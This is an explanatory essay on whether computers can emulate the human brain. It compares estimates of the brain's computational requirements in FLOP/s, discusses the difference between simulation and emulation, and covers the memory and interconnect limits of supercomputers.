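# Can a computer emulate the human brain, and would more computing power give it sight and understanding?

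## What the claim says

Whole brain emulation is the idea of building a computer model that copies the workings of a brain closely enough to behave as the brain does. A common sceptical view of it has two parts. No present computer can emulate a human brain, and faster hardware will only give systems that are powerful but blind, with no perception or understanding of the world. The view has no single author. Engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers have each argued for pieces of it, and the pieces do not stand or fall together, so it helps to split the view into three propositions:

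- Emulation: no computer that exists today can emulate a human brain.
- Computing power: more computing power will not by itself produce general intelligence, meaning the ability to handle roughly the range of problems that people handle.
- Blindness: the systems that more computing power does produce will lack perception, and they will also lack grounding, the link between a system's words or internal symbols and the things in the world they are about.

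Each of these propositions can be true while the others are false. If an engineer built a robot that saw and acted well without copying any brain, the blindness proposition would be false, but the emulation proposition could still be true. If someone emulated a full brain and ran it without eyes or ears, the emulation proposition would be false, but the emulated brain would still be blind in one sense.

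If "by itself" means without software, the computing-power proposition is trivially true, because a computer without software does nothing. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes the need for software as a basic objection to forecasts that use hardware alone to predict when human-level AI will arrive. He names the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the classic forecasters of this kind, and adds that both men saw the objection and had further arguments. Moravec still thought that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". The real disagreement is over whether more computing power can produce the software. In machine learning it partly does, because training (running a program over many examples while it adjusts itself) turns computation and data into software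 that nobody would otherwise know how to write. The version of the proposition worth testing is therefore that today's training methods, with more computing power and no new ideas, would stop short of general intelligence.

### The brain in numbers

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. The 86 billion figure is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 count in the brains of four men and calculated that four brains can only place the male average between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women, and their data give an average between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded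 outer layer, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron maintains a difference in electrical potential across its membrane. When incoming signals push that potential past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a spike runs down the axon, the cell's long output fibre. At the end of the axon is a junction called a synapse, where the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next neuron's potential. Modellers often represent a synapse's effect as a single number, the synaptic weight. Changes in these weights over time are a large part of what neuroscientists call plasticity, the main way brains learn.

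The brain is usually said to have about 100 trillion synapses, but some of the estimates Carlsmith collected are about 1,000 trillion. That is roughly 1,000 or 10,000 synapses per neuron. This tenfold difference matters more for the emulation proposition than the dispute over the number of neurons, because the most common way to estimate the brain's computation is to multiply the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes reach them.

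All of this runs on about 20 watts. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25.

The usual unit for comparing brains with machines is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs each second. An estimate in FLOP/s describes how much arithmetic a computer would need to do what neurons do, without assuming that neurons do arithmetic themselves. It leaves out other limits on a computer, such as memory. Even a fast processor sits idle if it cannot store the numbers it needs or fetch them in time.

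### Simulation and emulation

People often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, but the emulation proposition depends on the difference. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from an earlier roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. For example, a quartz clock that shows the same time as a pendulum clock simulates it without emulating it.

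Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Suppose a system has a state x(t), which changes under inputs I by a rule f, and which produces outputs by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule F for changing state, simulates the first if it starts from a nearly matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once each state of one system is matched with exactly one state of the other. On a strict reading, no model of a brain could pass, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, and a chaotic system drifts away from any copy whose starting state differs slightly. The two authors therefore suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

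Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model, a program that learns to continue text, trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far less information than anyone would need to determine the state of the writer's brain. If the model is asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

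Much of the argument about emulation is about which level of detail to copy. An emulator of an old computer copies what the processor and memory do to the stored information and ignores the electronics underneath, without losing anything of interest. No one yet knows which layer of a brain can safely be ignored in the same way. Anyone who says that a computer can or cannot emulate a brain has to specify the level, because the computing power required rises steeply as the detail gets finer.

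Zanichelli and colleagues propose minimum requirements for what they call a minimal brain emulation, to limit how loosely the word "emulation" is used. They grade models on the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the number of cell types, the amount of plasticity, the detail of each neuron, the time resolution, and whether the model includes the chemicals that modulate whole groups of neurons. A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate, and its accuracy has to be judged separately. They also reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original brain's neurons. A complete model of the human cortex would not qualify, because the cortex holds about 19% of the brain's neurons. None of the existing simulations they scored did well on every dimension, and as of September 2025 they placed work on mice and humans at the proof-of-concept stage.

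### Copying a brain and matching it

Someone who wants a machine that does what people do may have no interest in copying a brain. Carlsmith compares this to building a brick bridge when the only bridge you know of is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge, you might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to build one that does the same job. You wouldn't know the smallest number of bricks that could do it, and your bridge wouldn't need to look like the steel one. Similarly, Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be sufficient to match the brain's task performance, where a task is a required relation between inputs and outputs. He separates these estimates from ones that also require the machine to work in a brain-like way.

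Brain emulation might succeed without anyone understanding the result. Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as an important hypothesis that emulating a brain requires only a complete database of low-level facts about it, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. People could still not know why a patch of cortex is organised as it is, or how the parts together produce intelligence. A machine built to match human performance without copying a brain would not need this database, but its builders would need a way to design or train a program that can do the tasks.

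So evidence for one goal can be poor evidence for the other. For example, a chess program that beats every human player is no evidence about emulation, and a randomly wired network with as many neurons as a brain is very little evidence about intelligence. Few people in this debate take "cannot" in the emulation proposition to mean that emulation is impossible in principle. Sandberg and Bostrom base the case that it is possible in principle on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can compute anything that a physical process can compute. If brain activity is such a process, some computer could reproduce it. They add that this does not show the computation is feasible, and the proposition denies that it is feasible on existing machines.

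### One computer

Sceptics sometimes say that no "single computer" could emulate the human brain. The phrase can refer to machines of very different sizes: one chip, one server (a case that holds several chips with fast links between them), or a supercomputer (thousands of servers on a shared network that work on one problem).

By Carlsmith's figures, a single graphics chip in 2020 ran at about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, while Japan's Fugaku supercomputer ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and cost about $1 billion. LineShine, in Shenzhen, has led the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers since June 2026, with a measured speed of 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s (TOP500, 2026). The list counts it as one computer, though it has 13.8 million processor cores and draws 42 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). About two million brains would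 use the same amount of power. AI data centres may be a better guide to the upper limit, since they are now the biggest new installations. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI that puts the combined computing power of the two largest sites at about 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, a standard processor for AI work.

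The answer depends on which kind of computer the claim is about. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one graphics chip can already run a simplified model of an insect's entire nervous system. Runs that approach human scale, however, have needed large clusters. The supercomputer reading is the hardest for the sceptic to defend, and so the most informative. If no supercomputer can emulate a brain, then no chip can either, but a success on a supercomputer would not show that a single chip could do it.

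### Blind

"Blind" is a metaphor with at least three uses. Sometimes it means only that the system has no sensors, as with a supercomputer without a camera or a program that receives only text. Many systems are blind in this sense, but adding a camera is easy.

Saying that a computer lacks sight can also mean that it has a camera but uses it poorly. It may miss objects, misjudge distances, or fail to guide a hand to a cup. Experimenters can measure these failures, and the results may differ from one year's systems to the next.

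The philosophical use concerns grounding. The complaint is that the system uses the word "cup" correctly, and perhaps even labels pictures of cups correctly, while nothing inside it is about cups. Better scores on vision tests would not obviously answer this complaint. Nor would a lack of sight obviously prove it, since people blind from birth talk about the visible world and mean what they say. Whether a system has cameras is therefore a separate question from whether its words mean anything.

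### A claim with a date

Claims of this kind describe the computers of their time, and people tend to keep repeating them after those computers are obsolete. In November 2004, the computer engineer Steve Furber wrote in *A real-time simulation of the human brain* that the brain has capabilities "we are nowhere near to emulating with our artificial computing machines". His examples were understanding the visual world, controlling the muscles, and language. Because he wrote about emulating capabilities, by the later definitions he meant matching the brain's performance. The rest of the note is about copying the brain itself. He guessed that a real-time model would need about 10^17 instructions per second and 10^15 bytes of memory, one byte for each synapse. The best supercomputers of the day had not yet reached 10^15 operations per second.

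By Furber's own arithmetic, his statement is out of date on processing speed. LineShine performs about twenty times as many operations per second as he said were needed, though an instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same thing. But he also gave a reason that faster machines do not address. His hardware estimate assumed knowledge of how each neuron behaves and connects to the others, and he wrote that "we don't even know that much". Researchers could not say which features of a neuron matter for computation and which only keep the cell alive, nor how neurons encode information.

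The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, of the Salk Institute in California, made a similar comparison in March 2011 in a public lecture in Melbourne, that year's Graeme Clark Oration (University of Melbourne, *The Computational Brain*). According to the original news report, iTnews' *New hardware to enable a computational brain*, he said that the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-1A "cannot see as well as the bee", an animal with fewer than a million neurons, and could not fly as well as one either. A Slashdot summary by the user schliz (2011), *New Hardware Needed For Future Computational Brain*, has him saying that the most powerful supercomputer "still has trouble with vision, motion, and 'common sense'", but in the iTnews report that remark is about computers in general.

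Tianhe-1A performed 2.57 × 10^15 FLOP/s on four megawatts. LineShine is about 850 times as fast on roughly ten times the power. Whether it sees better than a bee depends on the program it runs. The same was true of Tianhe-1A in 2011, so the remark was as much about the vision software of the time as about the machine.

It also supports the computing-power proposition less than it appears to. Sejnowski's complaint, as iTnews reported it, was about cost. He thought artificial networks that learn from experience were "very, very powerful" but that nobody could afford to run them on supercomputers, so he called for cheaper, more parallel hardware that used less electricity. He seems to have expected a great deal from more computing power, provided the price came down.

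The emulation proposition is tested first because much of it depends on quantities, namely how many operations per second a human brain amounts to, whether one machine could hold and run a model of that size, and what the largest simulations so far did. Furber's other problem is next, which is what neuroscientists would have to know about a brain before anyone could fill in such a model correctly. The evidence on what extra computing power can and cannot achieve is separate, and it leads on to how well current systems see and act. The question of whether their words refer to anything comes last, since a system could pass every test of sight without settling it.

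## How many operations a human brain amounts to

Nobody can read a FLOP/s figure off a brain, so researchers have to estimate one. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts about this and sorted the estimates into four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the arithmetic it would take to model the brain's cells and connections.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, and scales up the program's cost to the whole brain.
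- The limit method divides the brain's energy supply by the least energy that physics allows for a computing step.
- The communication method starts from the amount of traffic that the brain's connections carry.

Carlsmith's own figures are for matching human performance, and an emulation may need a much faster machine.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Most published estimates use some version of the mechanistic method, and Carlsmith gives it the most weight. He starts by arguing that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

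For signals that cross synapses, the calculation is a multiplication:

synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

Low end: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13

High end: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17

Neurons can spike more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. Even those rates may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the more active cells. One estimate is that over 90% of neurons in the cat's visual cortex are nearly silent. Carlsmith relies mostly on an energy calculation that the neuroscientist Peter Lennie published in 2003. Lennie calculated that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. When he chose every assumption to minimize the energy each spike uses, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally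 consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body.

The lowest estimate is one FLOP per spike, because the simplest model only adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's membrane potential when a spike arrives. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this addition, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. But some real synapses release their chemicals on fewer than one spike in ten and others on more than nine in ten, and the effect of each release rises and fades over time. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike for that rise and fall alone. Carlsmith's upper estimate of 100 FLOP per spike covers this and leaves some room for what he may have missed.

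Within these ranges, the number of operations per spike affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 100, while the number of synapses and the spike rate each change it by a factor of ten. Nearly all published estimates use one basic operation per spike and differ in their figures for how many synapses there are and how often neurons fire. For example, Ray Kurzweil in 1999 multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second and got 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. With Carlsmith's spike rates and one FLOP per spike, the same connections need only 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

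The estimate depends even more on how often the computer updates each synapse. Carlsmith counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many simulations update every synapse at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened there. At intervals of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes. Carlsmith thinks a well-designed program could skip the idle updates. If he is wrong, his totals for synapses are too low by several orders of magnitude.

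### Working out when a neuron fires

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Since a brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons, this might look like a negligible extra. But a given synapse receives a spike about once a second at most, on Carlsmith's figures, while a simulation typically checks each neuron a thousand times a second or more. The two differences roughly cancel. The cost then depends on how detailed the neuron model is. Carlsmith works out the following totals for a brain of 10^11 neurons:

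| Neuron model | Cost per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP per 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 FLOP per ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, without the cell's shape | 120 FLOP per 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep network imitating a detailed cortical neuron | about 10^7 FLOP per ms | 10^21 |
| The detailed neuron model itself | perhaps 10^10 FLOP per ms | perhaps 10^24 |

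The Hodgkin–Huxley model tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium ions through the membrane, using equations based on experiments on the squid's giant axon. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich replaced these with two simpler equations, which he says reproduce the same kinds of firing. Carlsmith treats the Izhikevich model as a reasonable default and thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more than a machine would need to match human performance. He therefore uses 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for firing too.

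Part of his reason is that simple models have predicted the firing of neurons fairly well. In one study, a simple model predicted 96% of the spikes of a much more detailed model to within two milliseconds. In another, a simple model predicted about 60% of the spikes of a real pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type in the cortex, and about 82% of those of an interneuron, a type that mostly acts on its neighbours. These results wouldn't be enough to justify confidence on their own.

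The match between two models is weak evidence about real cells if the detailed model is wrong. Experimenters also often inject current straight into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites, the branching fibres where most inputs arrive. And nobody knows how accurate a prediction has to be. Carlsmith gives the analogy of someone who can predict the volume and turn-taking of human speech quite well but can't produce a meaningful sentence.

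Learning is one of the largest uncertainties in the method because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns. Carlsmith uses known learning rules as a guide. A simple rule that strengthens a synapse when both of its neurons are active might take three to five FLOP per update, and the standard way of training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Slower changes should add little. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry many synapses, appear or disappear over two weeks. Carlsmith therefore allows the same 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told him that the brain may also be adjusting its ion channels, which far outnumber synapses. If so, the estimate would have to be larger.

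Neurons also release neuropeptides, larger molecules that drift through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells, and non-neuronal cells called glia respond to neurons and influence them. These signals matter to behaviour, but most are slower or less precisely aimed than spikes. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of neuropeptide. Carlsmith's best guess is that these signals add little to the operations already counted for spikes and learning.

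### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec's estimate does not require a model of a neuron. He looked at the job of the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, and asked what a computer would need to do that job. In his short account on the website Edge, the retina has about a million effective pixels, and roughly ten times a second its neurons test each one for an edge, either still or moving. An efficient vision program needs about 100 calculations for a similar test:

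10^6 pixels × 10 tests per second × 100 calculations = 10^9 calculations per second

Moravec then scaled this up by a factor of about 100,000 to cover the whole brain, and got 10^14 calculations per second.

Both steps are open to doubt. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to different lighting. The scaling factor depends on whether you compare mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith's shorter summary of his work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives factors from 1,000 to a million, which scale Moravec's retina estimate up to 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith also considers deep neural networks (artificial networks with many layers) that predict the output of real retinal cells. These models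 would need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for one retina, or 10^16 to 10^20 for a brain. But the models may use far more arithmetic than the job requires, and the retina is more specialised and less able to learn than most of the brain.

Another estimate starts from the visual cortex, which holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. A network called EfficientNet-B2 sorts a picture into one of 1,000 categories using about 10^9 FLOP, so it needs 10^10 FLOP/s to sort ten pictures a second, about the rate at which people can recognise images. The visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning, so an estimate for the whole brain has to be higher than the 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s that comes from scaling up the network's figure by the cortex's share of neurons. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler made a broader comparison, using systems for vision, speech recognition and translation,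 and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough for the whole brain.

Moravec's number is for a program that would do the job of a few hundred neurons at a time. He wrote that emulating each neuron would take more computing, "maybe a lot". With emulation, though, nobody would have to invent an efficient program for each of the brain's functions.

### The energy limit

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a result in physics about the heat that a computer must give off. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, that is:

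1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit

A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, did the same division and got 1.6 × 10^22, because he used 1.3 × 10^−21 joules per bit, which is less than the formula gives. The results differ by a little over a factor of two, which hardly affects an argument about orders of magnitude.

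This limits how much information the brain can erase. It limits FLOP/s only if we assume that a computer would need no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. That is plausible if the brain's useful work consists of steps that discard information, as adding two numbers does when only the sum is kept. But Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for reversible steps, which lose no information. Nor does it limit the computation needed to simulate the brain's physics. A glass of water at rest erases no information of interest, yet simulating all its molecules would overwhelm any computer. An emulation of the brain at the level of molecules could likewise need far more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s without breaking any law of physics. Carlsmith accepts that the method is not conclusive, but he thinks matching human performance is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than the limit.

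The brain probably operates well below this limit. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. If the whole brain is that far from the minimum, it handles very roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second. This range is close to the mechanistic range, although a bit and a FLOP are different units.

Energy arguments can also go wrong in the other direction, as when some people assume a number of operations for the brain and then work out how much energy a computer would need to perform them. Sandberg points out that this "will give you any answer you want", because the result depends entirely on the number assumed.

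### Counting the traffic

The communication method compares how much information brains and computers move around. The research group AI Impacts measured this in traversed edges per second, the number of connections in a network that a machine can follow each second. It estimated 0.18 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^14 for the brain. The few computers it compared had about 1.7 billion traversed edges per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

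There is no strong reason to expect the same ratio in the brain. Engineers choose how much of a computer to devote to arithmetic and how much to moving data, and evolution may have produced a very different balance. Carlsmith had not checked these estimates and mentioned them mainly to encourage more work.

### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, which he says "may be very hard to create". He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These probabilities are his personal degrees of confidence. He is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards lower figures.

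The figure assumes the right software, enough memory and fast enough access to that memory. Under those assumptions, one working program would prove that a given speed is enough. It is harder to argue that the speed is necessary, because that requires showing that no more efficient program could do the same work at a lower speed.

### How the level of detail changes the figure

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gives a much wider range of estimates. Zanichelli and colleagues report it as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith cites a top figure of 10^43 from the same roadmap. That figure is for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules, which Zanichelli and colleagues' range evidently leaves out.

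The range is so wide because it covers several models of the brain, which differ in detail. The operations per second a model needs equal the number of things it tracks, times the operations needed to update each one, times the updates per second. All three tend to grow as the detail gets finer. A model that tracks only the average activity of groups of neurons needs 10^15 operations per second, the lowest figure in the range. A network of individually spiking neurons needs 10^18. A model of the metabolome, the many small molecules involved in a cell's chemistry, needs 10^25, and one that follows the states of protein complexes needs 10^27.

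These figures are very rough. Carlsmith notes that the figure of 10^18 for spiking networks does not seem to fit the roadmap's own method, because 10^15 items, at ten FLOP each and 1,000 steps a second, come to 10^19.

Representing a neuron's shape also takes more computation. A modeller can divide a neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. Some models use thousands of compartments, and a thousand Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron would raise the total for the brain from 10^17 to about 10^20 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough in many situations. The most detailed simulations follow individual atoms and usually cover less than a millionth of a second of activity. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic at present to emulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

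In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants suggested that the level of detail needed lay somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. Emulating the metabolome would require ten million times more computing speed than emulating the spiking network. LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list, is about twice as fast as the lower level requires and several million times too slow for the higher one. Whether it is fast enough to emulate a brain therefore depends on how much detail is needed.

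### The case for higher figures

In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about a million times Carlsmith's central figure. He argued that older estimates treated dendrites as passive cables. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, which amplify signals in neighbouring branches, and Dettmers argued that a single neuron therefore performs operations like those of a small convolutional network, an artificial network that passes small filters over an image.

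Most of Dettmers's total comes from the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and holds most of its neurons. It contains about 50 billion granule cells, with around 15 inputs each, and about 100 million Purkinje cells, with around 100,000 inputs each. Dettmers modelled a Purkinje cell with a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5, where the 5 is the number of time steps. He chose five because people take roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object, which is about 2.4 to 6 frames of video.

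He called the result a lower bound because it leaves out glia, gene regulation, chemical signalling inside the cell and the computation needed for learning. That follows only if he didn't overestimate the part he included, and some of his inputs look doubtful. He gives the brain about 10 trillion synapses, but also gives the average neuron at least 5,000, which would make more than 400 trillion. He has most neurons firing 50 to 1,000 times a second, far more than Lennie's energy calculation allows. The time a person takes to recognise an object is also a poor guide to how long a single dendrite needs to combine its inputs.

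David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London made a more careful case, in a preprint in 2020 and a journal article in 2021. As Carlsmith describes the preprint, they took a detailed computer model of one pyramidal cell from the cortex, fed it random inputs, and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which predicted the cell's spikes very accurately and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in its voltage. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. So most of the difficulty came from these receptors, whose effect on a neuron depends on its existing voltage.

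The seven-layer network performs about ten million multiplications, each with an addition, to simulate one neuron for one millisecond. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, excluding any computation for learning.

### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith takes this result as evidence for a high figure, but not strong evidence, because it came from a single study that was still unpublished when he wrote. The network also had to reproduce the voltage and individual spikes very precisely, which may be more than a brain needs. The result shows that seven layers were enough, but not that fewer would fail, and the three researchers themselves expected that a smaller network could do the same job.

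Carlsmith also distinguishes the computing power needed to predict a system from the computing that system can do. A hurricane cannot do the work of a supercomputer, even though forecasters need a supercomputer to predict one. The researchers proposed testing whether a living cortical neuron could learn a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that simple models miss a great deal. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

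Another reply is that the shape of dendrites limits how much computation they add. Dario Amodei, also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time, pointed out that dendrites branch like a tree, so each branch can only combine the inputs that reach it. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP, and each nonlinear step (one where the output is not proportional to the input) takes ten. Without dendrites, the neuron needs 1,010 FLOP per update. Dividing its inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, raises the total only to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total would be at most about eleven times as large as without dendrites.

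This argument is weak, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because it assumes that the model already performs operations for every input at every time step. His own estimate counts operations only for spikes that arrive. If a program had to update 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond, whether or not spikes arrived, the number of operations could rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000. He regards dendrites as probably the largest uncertainty in how many operations it takes to work out when neurons fire.

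Sandberg observed in 2016 that graphics chips, which he put at about 10^11 FLOP/s, could transcribe speech reasonably well. If a brain needed 10^22 FLOP/s, such a chip would have one hundred-billionth of the brain's power, and understanding speech surely uses a larger share of the brain than that. This is evidence against very high estimates of the computing power needed to match human performance, but not of the power needed to emulate the brain.

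Dettmers called it naive to suggest that engineers might find more efficient methods than the brain's. Brains use a lot of energy, he argued, so evolution must have made them extremely efficient. Carlsmith counters that evolution had to work with slow cells and a limited energy supply, and could never redesign the brain from scratch, so an engineer without those limits may be able to do the same tasks with less computation. Both men are partly guessing. Even if evolution found a very good solution for an animal whose brain runs on 20 watts, that solution would not necessarily take the fewest operations on a computer.

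### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not replaced these figures. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s to estimate how many digital minds the world's computers could run. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17, as a unit for comparing the computing power of civilisations. Its author states that there is no canonical figure and that a computer this fast would not necessarily reproduce a human mind. The paper also gives each synapse 4.7 distinguishable states, but the 2015 study it cites measured 4.7 bits, which is about 26 states.

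The agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than it seems because both rely on earlier estimates. One takes its number directly from Carlsmith, and the other draws on earlier reviews, including Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues used the same roadmap for their range in 2025. Newer estimates would be stronger evidence if they came from new measurements, such as how often neurons fire across the whole human brain, or how much of the activity in a dendrite affects the cell's output.

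## Whether one machine could hold and run it

A single AI chip can already reach the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain's performance. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips owned by the AI company xAI, at over 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 10^15 per chip. These are operations on 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 64-bit numbers used for the TOP500 ranking. But no such chip could run even a simplified copy of a human brain, because the data for the synapses would not fit in its memory.

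Memory capacity is the number of bytes a machine can keep close enough to its processors to use while it runs. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between that memory and the processors. A model too big for one chip also depends on the interconnect, the network of links that carries data from chip to chip. The interconnect has its own bandwidth and a latency, which is the delay before a message arrives.

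### What the machine does at each step

Most large simulations divide the neurons among many processors and advance in short steps, often a tenth of a millisecond of brain time. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. Each processor updates its own neurons, collects their spikes in a buffer, and exchanges buffers with the other processors. It then looks up every synapse that the incoming spikes reach and adds each synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's input, at a time set by that synapse's delay.

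No processor can run ahead of the others by more than the shortest synaptic delay, because a spike still on its way from another processor might change what its neurons do. In the network that Schöfmann and colleagues tested, the shortest delay is 0.1 milliseconds. The processors therefore exchange spikes 10,000 times for every second of brain activity, and to keep up with real time they must finish each round within 100 microseconds.

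A round involves little arithmetic. A simple point neuron, a model that ignores the cell's shape, can need as few as 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond. The processors spend most of their time waiting for data, which is hard to fetch. If a neuron's few thousand outgoing synapses are scattered over several thousand chips, each chip holds only one or two of them, in unrelated places in its memory. Spreading the work over more machines also adds delay as they exchange data. *Computational characteristics and hardware implications of brain tissue simulations* (2019), a thesis from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, identified interconnect latency as the root cause of lost performance in distributed simulations.

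Hardware trends have made this imbalance worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over a decade, those rates multiply processing speed by roughly 240, memory bandwidth by ten and interconnect bandwidth by five. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. Memory capacity has also lagged. In 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator had 41 × 10^12 FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 5,400 terabytes, or about 42,000 times the speed but only 540 times the memory.

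### How much memory a human brain would need

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one mouse neuron, together with its synapses, takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s. The range covers point neurons and neurons divided into five compartments. If human neurons cost the same, the totals for 86 billion of them are:

86 × 10^9 × 15 to 30 kilobytes ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes

86 × 10^9 × 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s ≈ 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

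Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has the largest memory of any single graphics chip in the comparison, at 288 gigabytes. Holding an emulated human brain in memory would take about 4,500 to 9,000 of these chips.

The online summary of their work, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), directly gives figures for the human brain of about 1 to 3 petabytes and about 10^19 FLOP/s. The first agrees with the calculation above, but the second is 30 to 400 times higher. The summary's FLOP/s figure for the mouse is also 50 to 100 times higher than the total in the main text, so scaling up to a human does not explain the mismatch.

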